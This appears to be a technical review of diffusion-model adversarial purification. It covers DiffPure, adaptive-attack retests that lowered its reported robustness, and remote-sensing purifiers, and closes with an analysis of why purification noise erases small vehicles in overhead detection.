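A diffusion model learns to undo a process that gradually turns an image into noise, usually over 1,000 steps. If $x$ is the clean image, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the noisy image after $t$ steps is

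$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for every pixel value. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the image fades out as the noise grows.

To train the model, the program picks a random step $t$ and adds the matching amount of noise $\epsilon$ to a clean image. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise from the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$, multiplied by a weight that depends on $t$.

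The trained network can then run the process in reverse. One reverse step is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. The step subtracts a small share of the estimated noise, rescales the image and adds a little fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$. An image generator starts from pure noise at step 1,000. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start partway instead. Their purifier, DiffPure, works as follows:

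1. It adds noise to the incoming image with the first formula, up to a chosen step $t^*$.
2. It runs the reverse steps from $t^*$ back to 0.
3. It passes the result to the classifier.

### Choosing the noise level

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to about step 100. With the usual settings, the image keeps 95% of its contrast at that point, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels. A perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 7.6, which is much smaller than the typical noise at any single pixel.

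The image content survives because it covers many pixels. The noise drops to about 4 levels when averaged over a block of 10 × 10 pixels, so a car 40 levels lighter than the road still stands out. Over a windshield of 2 × 3 pixels, the noise averages about 17 levels and could easily hide the windshield.

Nie and colleagues prove that the statistical difference between clean and attacked images shrinks steadily as the noise grows, but this doesn't guarantee that much of the difference is gone by step 100. If a perturbation moves each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, someone who knew the pattern could compare it with the whole noisy image and find a match about ten standard deviations above chance. The denoising network isn't given the pattern, but an adaptive attacker can search for one that affects the network's output. Broad changes are also harder to hide with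 noise than fine ones. Brightening a whole 10 × 10 block by 8 levels still shifts the block's average by 7.6 after noise is added, while the noise in that average is only 4.

More noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for DiffPure on ImageNet under an adaptive attack.

| Noise added up to step | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
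|---|---|---|
| 200 | 74.0 | 40.6 |
| 300 | 72.9 | 48.2 |
| 400 | 61.7 | 41.7 |

### DiffPure's original results

Nie and colleagues tried to test DiffPure against an attacker with full knowledge, which few designers of purifiers had done. To keep memory use constant, they calculated the gradient with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process governed by a differential equation. The method calculates the gradient by solving a second equation that retraces this process from the purified image, so the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver.

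They ran AutoAttack with this gradient, averaged over 20 random draws, on 512 images from each dataset. The table compares DiffPure with the most robust adversarially trained classifiers from their comparison, excluding those that used extra training data.

| Dataset, classifier and budget | Adversarial training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, attacked (%) | DiffPure, clean (%) | DiffPure, attacked (%) |
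|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8 levels | 87.5 | 65.2 | 89.0 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4 levels | 64.0 | 37.9 | 67.8 | 40.9 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, 4 levels | 68.5 | 39.3 | 71.2 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, 4 levels | 66.5 | 35.5 | 73.6 | 43.2 |

On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, an eyeglasses classifier had 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 90.6% under attack with a budget of 16 levels. The test was weaker because it used BPDA.

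DiffPure also seemed to handle attacks that adversarially trained classifiers had not been trained against. When the attack slightly bent CIFAR-10 images instead of changing their brightness, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while classifiers trained against brightness changes kept 5% to 8%.

In one of their experiments, removing the fresh noise from the reverse steps lowered accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but it could equally mean that the attack worked properly only when there was less randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the randomness of diffusion purifiers has raised this concern about hidden gradients.

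### Four retests of DiffPure

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) was the first of several papers to attack DiffPure with better gradients. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) and *ADBM* (2024) followed, and the most thorough retest is *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024). The table shows the accuracy that DiffPure kept on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels, with two sizes of classifier.

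| Test | Gradient | An image counts as correct if the classifier is right on | WideResNet-28-10 (%) | WideResNet-70-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | One purification | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| Kang and colleagues | Recomputation | One purification | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| *ADBM* | Full gradient | One purification | – | 45.8 |
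| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected recomputation | All of 20 purifications | 30.9 | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected recomputation | All of 10 purifications | – | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected recomputation | A majority of 10 purifications | – | 39.5 |

### Replacing the adjoint method

Lee and Kim suspected that the numerical solver was at fault. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in a few long steps instead of many short ones, so they calculated the gradient through a shortened process that fits in memory, then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. This approximate gradient worked much better than the supposedly exact one from the adjoint method. Under the same PGD attack with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with the shortened process.

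They found the same problem in SODEF, a defense that isn't based on diffusion. With gradients from the adjoint method, SODEF seemed to raise an already robust classifier's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%. With gradients from ordinary backpropagation, the accuracy was only 49.3%, so the defense had made the classifier less robust.

The result also depended on the attack. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD with EOT. Kang and colleagues suggest that attacks on random purifiers may stop too early, because a single misclassification can be due to chance. They therefore keep optimizing images that the classifier has already misclassified, so that it fails on them more often.

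Kang and colleagues replaced the approximation by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. This handled all 1,000 steps on one graphics card, whereas storing everything ran out of memory before 30 steps. Because they worried that the gradient would vanish across so many layers, they also added a second loss, which pushes the image at intermediate denoising steps away from the noisy image at the same step of the noise-adding process. On ImageNet, the attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from the original 41–44% to 28–33%.

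Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. Under attack, one such classifier was 69.0% accurate on its own, 58.2% accurate behind a diffusion purifier with 100 steps of noise, and 53.0% accurate with 200 steps. The purifier gave the attacker another network to exploit, and the errors it introduced outweighed the benefit of its cleaning.

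### Errors in the exact gradients

Recomputation is exact in principle, but Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in every earlier implementation they examined. Rounding in a widely used software library could make the recomputed steps fall at slightly different times from the original ones. Some attacks averaged too few random draws because they purified the copies one at a time, which made more draws too slow. Running the copies in parallel allowed up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10.

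When all ten purifications were required to succeed, correcting an earlier implementation of the full-gradient attack lowered DiffPure's result from 36.9% to 17.2%.

They also found that the extra loss in DiffAttack was unnecessary once the gradient was correct. It made no difference to the majority vote on CIFAR-10, and it weakened the attack on ImageNet. With one ImageNet classifier, accuracy was 42.2% under the attack with the extra loss and 32.8% under the plain attack. The vanishing gradient that Kang and colleagues tried to work around was probably not the main obstacle.

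Purifiers that steer the denoising toward the input image had an even larger gradient problem. GDMP, one of these, does this at each step to preserve the image's content. Lee and Kim measured the effect of this steering under two attacks on CIFAR-10.

| GDMP's steering | Clean (%) | BPDA attack (%) | Attack through shortened process (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Toward the input's pixel values | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
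| Toward the input's structure | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

The difference does not appear in the BPDA results. Steering raises clean accuracy by preserving the input, but this also preserves the attack when the input is an attacked image.

MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The paper reports over 92% accuracy under adaptive attack. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which standard software leaves out unless the user asks for it. When Kassis and colleagues included it, the smaller classifier was correct on all 128 purifications for only 2.7% of images, and on a majority of purifications for 25.8%.

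### One purification or several

Because a diffusion purifier is random, the same attacked image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. If each purification of an image has an independent 10% chance of failing, the defense will usually pass a single test on that image, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, raised this objection and argued that EOT has a related weakness. EOT averages gradients over all random draws, so it mixes misleading gradients from purifications that the attacker can't beat with useful gradients from those it can. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications.

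Kassis and colleagues dispute DiffHammer's benefit. When they reran it with corrected gradients, it lowered DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by only 1.2 points more than the plain attack did, or three images out of 256. They also dismiss its lead in the all-ten test, 10.2% compared with 17.2%, as random variation. That explanation is less convincing, because a gap of 18 images is larger than chance would usually produce. Concentrating on vulnerable purifications may well help an attacker who needs only one success.

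Which score matters depends on how often the attacker can try. The all-ten score is relevant for a spammer, who can resend a message. Someone who alters a satellite image in transit may have only one chance before the operator's software processes it. In that case, the scores for a single purification are closer to the actual risk. The operator can also purify the image several times and take a majority vote, as Kassis and colleagues recommend. Majority voting raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.1% to 91.0% but takes ten times as much computation.

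### Smooth changes that survive the noise

The majority vote resists ordinary perturbations because random noise easily disrupts fine patterns. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack that makes broad changes. It passes the image through a series of smoothing filters, which change neighboring pixels together, and optimizes the filter weights separately at each pixel. The attack limits the overall change using a perceptual score from a network that estimates how different two images look to people, but it sets no limit on individual pixels.

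Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy with majority voting fell to 2.7% and 3.1% for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and to 0% for all three ImageNet classifiers. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a shift across a whole block of pixels survived noise that would hide a change to a single pixel.

These figures can't be compared with results for adversarial training at 8 brightness levels, because the attacker had a different budget. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier didn't solve the problem either, as the combination kept only 0.8% accuracy.

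### The defenders' replies

Several groups have proposed better diffusion purifiers since DiffPure. The accuracy each group reports depends heavily on the attacks it chose. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8 levels.

| Purifier | Clean (%) | BPDA with EOT (%) | PGD with EOT, approximate gradient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, as retested by Lee and Kim | 90.1 | 81.5 | 46.8 |
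| Lee and Kim's own purifier | 90.2 | 88.4 | 55.8 |
| Purify++ | 89.9 | 83.3 | – |
| Stronger noise in important regions | 93.2 | 86.7 | 59.4 |
| TARO, two noise levels | 93.4 | 88.9 | 88.3 |

Lee and Kim's own purifier adds and removes noise eight times, with light noise first and heavier noise later, and combines ten such runs.

*Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) changes the diffusion model itself, adding noise without fading the image so that different images stay distinguishable for longer. It also uses a more accurate solver and adjusts how much fresh noise goes into each reverse step. But the strongest attack in the paper is BPDA, under which Purify++ scores only about two points above DiffPure. Since DiffPure's BPDA score overstated its robustness by more than 30 points, the result is weak evidence of how Purify++ would do against a full-gradient attack.

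Pei and colleagues add more noise to the regions where the classifier's internal activations are strongest, which they treat as the important ones, and less elsewhere. They apply a threshold to the activations to get a mask of these regions. The purifier first removes the heavy noise inside the mask, using the lightly noised surroundings as context, and then cleans the whole image. On ImageNet they report 74.5% clean accuracy and 60.1% under PGD with EOT, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained classifier they compared.

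That attack followed Lee and Kim's advice to use a shortened process, and it ran for 20 steps on ImageNet. It is a serious adaptive test, but it has both of the problems that DiffBreak exposed, because the gradient was approximate and the results don't require several purifications to all succeed. The mask also makes the attack harder, because a threshold passes no useful gradient. An attacker could try to shift the classifier's attention so that the heavy noise lands in the wrong place.

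The highest scores come from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*. Their purifier adjusts the image gradually instead of noising and denoising it once. At each round it makes two noisy copies and denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives a detailed estimate $u_f$, and the heavily noised one gives a coarse estimate $u_c$ with less of the perturbation left. The purifier then moves the image toward

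$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

When γ is below 1, the target lies between the two estimates and loses detail. Robustness to perturbations with a per-pixel limit peaked at γ = 1.5, which exaggerates the difference between the estimates.

TARO's 88.3% accuracy depends on a one-step approximation of the gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full optimization, accuracy fell to 71.1%. They used only 128 images, so the margin of error is about eight points either way. Lee and Kim had also found AutoAttack to be the weaker attack on diffusion purifiers.

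A second version adds a model of what perturbations look like, trained on generated attacks. It kept 87.5% accuracy under the full-gradient AutoAttack and 90.1% under the smooth attack from DiffBreak, tested on 64 images in three trials. The same attack reduced a standard diffusion purifier to 0%, so the attack code does work against that purifier. Wesego and Rooshenas also removed a step that might have blocked gradients, and accuracy under the approximate attack barely changed.

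These checks are better than most, but the scores are so close to clean accuracy that a weak attack is still a plausible explanation. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that leaving out part of the gradient can severely inflate results for such purifiers. DiffPure's designers also ran an adaptive test, but only outside groups found what it had missed. Before treating the result as settled, it would be worth running a longer PGD attack through the full optimization on several hundred images and checking that accuracy reaches zero when the perturbation budget is very large.

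### Comparison with adversarial training

For DiffPure itself, the retests reverse the original ranking. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any attack that Kassis and colleagues ran within the pixel budget. The ImageNet tests used eight purifications instead of ten. The adversarially trained classifiers were tested with AutoAttack. They always give the same answer for the same image, so repeated attempts with it don't help the attacker.

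| Defense | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, attacked at 8 levels (%) | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, attacked at 4 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.8 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| DiffPure, majority vote | 91.0 | 38.3 | 77.0 | 29.7 |
| DiffPure, every purification must succeed | 89.1 | 10.2 | 74.2 | 12.1 |

The classifiers are WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-50-2 on ImageNet. DiffPure keeps some robustness, more than the early learned denoisers did, but considerably less than adversarial training. Pei et al. and TARO report higher robustness than adversarial training on at least one dataset, but no work covered here has yet put them through the same retest.

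On clean images, DiffPure with a majority vote is more accurate than adversarial training, by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than eight on ImageNet. A single purification lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points on CIFAR-10, where an undefended classifier reaches 94.8%. The drop on ImageNet is less certain, because estimates of ResNet-50's clean accuracy with DiffPure range from 67.8% to 74.0%, compared with about 76% without it.

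Diffusion purification is also very effective against attackers who don't know about it. Zhang and colleagues measured 89.6% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack targeted the classifier alone. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, found 67.0% in a similar test on ImageNet. This protection depends on the attacker not guessing that a diffusion purifier is in use, since an attacker who does can use a public diffusion model as a substitute for the real one.

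### Running time

DiffPure runs its denoising network about 100 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 150 times for an ImageNet one. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out real-time use. Taking a majority vote over ten purified copies raises the count to 1,000 or more, and Lee and Kim's purifier needs 4,700 runs per image.

Zhang and colleagues cut Purify++ from 60 network runs to 16 and lost only 1.3 points of accuracy under an attack that ignored the purifier. Fewer denoising steps may therefore be enough against that kind of attack, but Lee and Kim found that more steps can improve robustness when the attacker takes the purifier into account.

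At 150 runs per tile, a large overhead image cut into 36 tiles would need 5,400 runs of the denoising network before detection starts. Each 1,024 × 1,024 tile also has 16 times as many pixels as the 256 × 256 images that the ImageNet diffusion model processes, so each run would take much longer.

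## Diffusion models trained on remote-sensing images

DiffPure and its successors rely on diffusion models trained on ordinary photographs, and such models do much worse on overhead images. For *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2024), Yu, Ghamisi and Xu therefore trained their own models on remote-sensing images. Their purifier, UAD-RS, adds noise and then removes it, as DiffPure does.

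They trained a separate diffusion model for each of four datasets, none of which involves box detection:

- UC Merced has 2,100 aerial images for scene classification, each 256 pixels wide.
- AID has 10,000 Google Earth images of 30 scene types, each 600 pixels wide. One pixel covers between 0.5 and 8 meters.
- Vaihingen has 33 aerial images of about 2,500 × 1,900 pixels for semantic segmentation, with six land-cover classes and pixels 9 cm wide.
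- Zurich Summer has 20 satellite images of about 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, also for segmentation, with eight classes and pixels 62 cm wide.

### Choosing the noise level automatically

To balance removing the perturbation against preserving the scene, UAD-RS chooses the noise level as follows:

1. It takes a random sample of the attacked images in the test set.
2. It purifies the sample once at each of several noise levels.
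3. It runs the purified images and a set of clean images through the classifier and records the classifier's internal features for both.
4. It measures the distance between the two sets of features and uses the noise level with the smallest distance for the whole test set.

The distance is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers normally use to judge image generators. In its standard form it is

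$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_p-\mu_c\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_c-2(\Sigma_p\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\mu_c$ are the average features of the purified and clean images, and $\Sigma_p$ and $\Sigma_c$ describe how the features vary and vary together. Suppose there is only one feature, with an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on clean images, and 2.5 and 1.5 on purified ones. The FID is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. FID usually takes its features from a network trained on everyday photographs. Yu and colleagues call their version "task-guided" because it uses the classifier that they want to protect.

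The method needs no labels, but FID compares whole sets of images, so it can miss errors in individual ones. If an attack gave every harbor the features of a beach and vice versa, the two sets could match perfectly while the classifier got every image wrong.

Second, the sample consists entirely of attacked images, which an operator can't assemble without already knowing which images are attacked. In a normal stream, nearly all images are clean. Unaltered clean images match other clean images best, so the lowest noise level would score best and the few attacked images would get through.

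### Two earlier denoisers for scene classification

The same three researchers had already built a simpler purifier. Xu, Yu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, trained a network, TGDN, to turn attacked images back into clean ones. Its loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{pixel}} + 0.001\,L_{\mathrm{feature}} + L_{\mathrm{class}}$$

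The first part compares the cleaned image with the original pixel by pixel. The other two compare a ResNet18 classifier's internal features and its class probabilities on the two images. The training attacks came from the iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM).

The TGDN experiments used 16 classifiers and ready-made attacked images from UAE-RS, a public benchmark. The Mixcut attack produced these images using a substitute model, so this was a transfer attack. The table gives averages over the 16 classifiers.

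| Purifier, under Mixcut | UC Merced accuracy (%) | AID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.8 |
| JPEG at quality 25 | 36.8 | 22.2 |
| HiNet | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| TGDN | 65.0 | 58.7 |

HiNet has the same network design as TGDN but lacks its feature and class losses, so those losses probably account for most of the 11 to 14 point difference between them. This agrees with Liao and colleagues' finding that a denoiser should learn from the classifier's output as well as from pixels.

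The exception is ResNet18, the classifier that guided the training. On UC Merced, TGDN raised ResNet18's accuracy only from 3.0% to 9.9%, while every other classifier reached at least 59%. ResNet18 also had by far the lowest accuracy without a purifier, which suggests that the substitute model used to make the Mixcut images was a ResNet18 too. If so, TGDN worked well when the classifier's architecture differed from the substitute's but failed when the two matched, even though the attack was not adapted to the denoiser.

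*Perturbation-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents PSGAN, a network that estimates the perturbation instead of the clean image, scales the estimate and subtracts it from the attacked image. The method also retrains the classifier on clean, attacked and reconstructed images, so it combines purification with adversarial training and requires access to the classifier.

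### Scores against seven attacks

Yu and colleagues compared UAD-RS with both methods against seven attacks. In five of them, the attacker knew the classifier's weights: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), IFGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), Jitter, and TPGD, a variant of PGD that pushes the classifier's predictions away from those on the clean image. The other two, Mixcut and Mixup, were transfer attacks from UAE-RS.

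The table gives average accuracy over four classifiers: AlexNet, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and RegNetX-400MF. Without a purifier, the classifiers averaged 93.9% on clean images from AID and 94.7% on those from UC Merced.

| Attack (accuracy, %) | AID, no purifier | AID, TGDN | AID, PSGAN | AID, UAD-RS | UC Merced, UAD-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1 | 33.7 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 76.9 |
| IFGSM | 0.0 | 27.5 | 53.1 | 60.2 | 66.0 |
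| CW | 0.0 | 27.9 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
| Jitter | 3.9 | 35.3 | 78.5 | 73.9 | 79.4 |
| TPGD | 28.2 | 33.4 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| Mixcut | 13.7 | 23.1 | 35.8 | 43.4 | 54.6 |
| Mixup | 7.1 | 20.7 | 29.3 | 37.5 | 54.1 |

UAD-RS recovers a lot of accuracy without training on any of these attacks. But even against ordinary attacks, it leaves the classifiers 20 to 56 points below their clean accuracy on AID. Diffusion purifiers did better on ImageNet photographs when the attacks didn't take the purifier into account.

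UAD-RS's lead over PSGAN is also smaller than Yu and colleagues suggest. They describe PSGAN as marginally better "in some instances", but on AID PSGAN was better in 11 of the 28 combinations of classifier and attack, by up to 14 points. Over all 28, UAD-RS led by only 2.4 points on average. The stronger argument for UAD-RS is convenience, because it doesn't change the classifier.

The comparison with TGDN is hard to trust because TGDN did far worse here than in its own paper on the same kind of Mixcut images from AID.

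| Classifier (AID under Mixcut, accuracy in %) | TGDN, original paper | TGDN, as retested | UAD-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 63.4 | 22.9 | 48.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.2 | 14.5 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 24.2 | 19.8 | 34.8 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 64.8 | 35.2 | 59.4 |

The older denoiser beats the diffusion model with three of the four classifiers by the original figures. The two papers trained their classifiers separately, which explains some of the difference but probably not 40 points. With RegNetX, the retested TGDN scored between 30% and 36% under all seven attacks, regardless of their strength. With DenseNet-121, it lowered accuracy under FGSM from 46.1% to 42.0%. These results would make sense if the retrained denoiser damaged the images so much that the attack hardly mattered.

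### Land-cover maps

For segmentation, the score in the table is the share of pixels classified correctly, averaged over four models (U-Net, PSPNet, FCN-8s and LinkNet). Without the purifier, these models averaged 83.4% on clean Vaihingen images and 74.6% on clean Zurich images.

| Attack (pixels correct, %) | Vaihingen, no purifier | Vaihingen, UAD-RS | Zurich, no purifier | Zurich, UAD-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
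| FGSM | 75.1 | 79.1 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| IFGSM | 45.3 | 72.7 | 51.6 | 66.4 |
| CW | 31.0 | 69.7 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Jitter | 73.7 | 78.8 | 67.1 | 72.2 |
| TPGD | 53.9 | 77.8 | 59.9 | 70.6 |
| Mixcut | 37.1 | 64.6 | 54.9 | 60.6 |
| Mixup | 35.6 | 63.2 | 52.2 | 57.7 |

Purified scores are closer to the clean scores than they are in scene classification, partly because several of the attacks do less damage. In two cases on Zurich, the purifier slightly lowered the score. For example, FCN-8s fell from 64.0% to 62.1% under Mixcut.

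The Zurich figures for TGDN cannot be used for comparison because they are all identical to the Vaihingen figures. One of them, 80.9% for PSPNet under attack, is also higher than PSPNet's clean score on Zurich.

Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels classified correctly, mostly reflects large areas such as roofs and trees. Yu and colleagues also report F1, which normally gives each class equal weight in segmentation. For FCN-8s on Vaihingen under the CW attack, pixel accuracy after purification was 70% of its clean value, but F1 was only 57% of its clean value, so performance probably fell more on some of the rarer classes. Cars are one of these rarer classes, but at 9 cm per pixel a car covers about 1,000 pixels. Even a separate score for cars would therefore be little evidence about vehicles in satellite images, which cover far fewer pixels.

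The clean scores all come from models without the purifier, so they don't show how much purification itself lowers performance. PSPNet scored 83.6% on clean Vaihingen images and 81.8% on purified images under FGSM, one of the mildest attacks, so the purifier probably lowers that model's score by two points at most. The scene classification results don't allow a similar estimate, because even the mildest attack there lowers scores severely.

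### An attacker who knows about the diffusion model

Yu and colleagues tested UAD-RS against seven attacks, none of which took the purifier into account. They computed the white-box attacks from each classifier or segmentation model alone and used existing Mixcut and Mixup images.

With UAD-RS in place, transfer attacks made without the classifier's weights did more damage than white-box attacks, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. On AID, accuracy was 37.5% under Mixup, a transfer attack, and 60.5% under CW, a white-box attack. Yu and colleagues describe Mixcut and Mixup as higher-intensity attacks, so larger perturbations may be part of the reason. Still, an attacker with full knowledge should be able to do at least as much damage as Mixup did.

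The full-gradient attacks on DiffPure should work on this purifier with few changes, since it has the same design. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) also concludes that attacks through the whole denoising chain can break diffusion-based defenses. The automatic noise level adds little protection because it is one number for a whole test set, and an attacker who doesn't know it can average the gradient over the few candidates. Yu and colleagues also planned to release their diffusion models, in which case an attacker would not need to train a substitute.

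### Images from a different source

One diffusion model handles all seven attacks, but it works less well on images unlike those it was trained on. When Yu and colleagues purified attacked AID images with the model trained on UC Merced, accuracy averaged 45.8% over the four classifiers and seven attacks, compared with 58.8% for the model trained on AID. A diffusion model tends to make images look like its training images, so an operator who switches to a new satellite or region may need a new model. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that a purifier should also work on unfamiliar images.

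The amount of data needed to train such a model is uncertain. Wang, Lau and colleagues estimate about 10,000 images, even when training starts from an existing model, and note that a single drone site usually yields only hundreds of labeled images. UC Merced has only 2,100 images, so the requirement may be lower. Diffusion models also don't need labels, and unlabeled aerial footage is plentiful.

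*Adversarial Defense Method Based on Latent Representation Guidance* describes a denoiser for remote-sensing scene classification that, like UAD-RS, learns from clean images alone. The denoiser converts the image to a compact code, then adjusts the code step by step using a score for the quality of the reconstruction.

### Purifiers from 2026

*Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) describes a two-stage defense. First, a diffusion model restores the pixels, with filters that weaken the fine detail where most perturbations lie. The second stage, inside the classifier, compares the early features with a statistical model of normal ones and randomly switches off channels. A channel is more likely to be switched off if it is vulnerable or if the image's features look unusual. This stage is meant to stop small remaining perturbations from growing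 as they pass through the network, the problem that Liao and colleagues found with pixel-trained denoisers.

The tests cover UC Merced and AID with several classifiers and types of attack. The abstract reports better robustness than other methods and a good balance between robustness and clean accuracy, but it gives no figures and mentions no adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker would need EOT to handle the random channels, and could also try to keep the early features looking normal. The emphasis on fine detail is a particular concern for detection, because a vehicle a few pixels wide is almost entirely fine detail.

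*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) applies purification to synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are built from reflected radio waves. A vehicle appears in them as a cluster of bright points where metal surfaces reflect strongly. The purifier, SGCIF-VAE, is a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a range of possible codes. It uses the arrangement of the bright points to guide the reconstruction, on the grounds that perturbations disturb this arrangement less than they disturb the image's appearance. It also learns to separate information about the type of vehicle from everything else, which it filters out.

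On MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of military vehicles, accuracy was over 90% under weak perturbations and over 60% under stronger ones. Each MSTAR image shows one vehicle that has already been located, so this tests classification and skips the hard part of detection. The abstract mentions no attack through the autoencoder. Optical satellite and drone images have no equivalent of the bright points, so the method would not transfer directly to them.

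### Small objects and strong noise

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of diffusion purification for detectors that draw bounding boxes on overhead images. *DisPatch* (2025) uses diffusion models to protect general object detectors from adversarial patches, and *Diffbias* uses them to locate patches. The closest work on overhead images is ARMOR by Wang, Lau and colleagues, who trained the detector itself and did not test a diffusion purifier.

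Results from scene classification may not carry over to object detection. If ten cars vanish from an image of a parking lot, a classifier can still correctly label the scene a parking lot, but a detector will miss ten cars.

The noise that a purifier adds affects small objects most. Suppose an object differs from its background by $c$ at each of its $n$ pixels, and the purifier adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over the whole object reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

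$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{c\,\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a contrast of 0.1 is about 13 brightness levels, and noise of 0.3, close to what DiffPure adds on CIFAR-10, is about 38. At this contrast and noise level, a car that covers about 50 pixels at 40 cm per pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.4, while a building of 5,000 pixels has a ratio of about 24.

The car is unmistakable at a ratio of 24, but at 2.4 it can be confused with noise. A tile of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels contains about 21,000 car-sized areas. Even on a uniform background, noise alone would make nearly 200 of them look at least as bright as the car does on average.

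A perfectly trained diffusion model draws its reconstruction from the plausible originals in proportion to their probability. Suppose that 1% of such spots on a road contain a car. At a ratio of 2.4, the typical evidence from a real car raises the odds of a car over bare road about 16-fold, which raises the probability of a car from 1% to only 14%. The model would therefore restore the car in about one run out of seven and fill in bare road in the other six. Purifying the image ten times and taking a majority vote, which helps in classification, would erase the car almost every time.

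This calculation is deliberately simple, and its result depends heavily on contrast. A white car 40 levels lighter than the road has a ratio of 7.4 under the same noise and would nearly always survive, although its windshield might not. Losing such details also matters because, according to *Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing* (2025), detectors find small objects mainly in features that preserve fine detail.

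Lowering the noise would preserve both the faint car and the attack. A perturbation of 8 brightness levels is weaker than the car at any single pixel, but the attacker can also spread it over the surroundings. Over 50 × 50 pixels, a pattern of that strength has a ratio of about 10, more than four times the car's. As with DiffPure, an adaptive attacker can search for a pattern that still influences the result. By this ratio, noise strong enough to hide the attack would hide the car first. *NADD* (2026) identifies the same conflict between stronger noise and faithful reconstruction as a limit on the robustness of existing diffusion purifiers for classification.

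A purifier designed for image classification can make an object detector much less accurate. *ODPure* (2026), a defense against backdoors in object detectors, tests one such purifier, ZIP, which also uses a diffusion model. On COCO, a dataset of ground-level photographs, ZIP lowered a YOLO detector's mAP from 52.8% to 30.6%, while ODPure, which was designed for detection, kept it at 52.0%. The objects in COCO are mostly much larger than vehicles in satellite images.

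## Patch removal for general object detectors under adaptive attack

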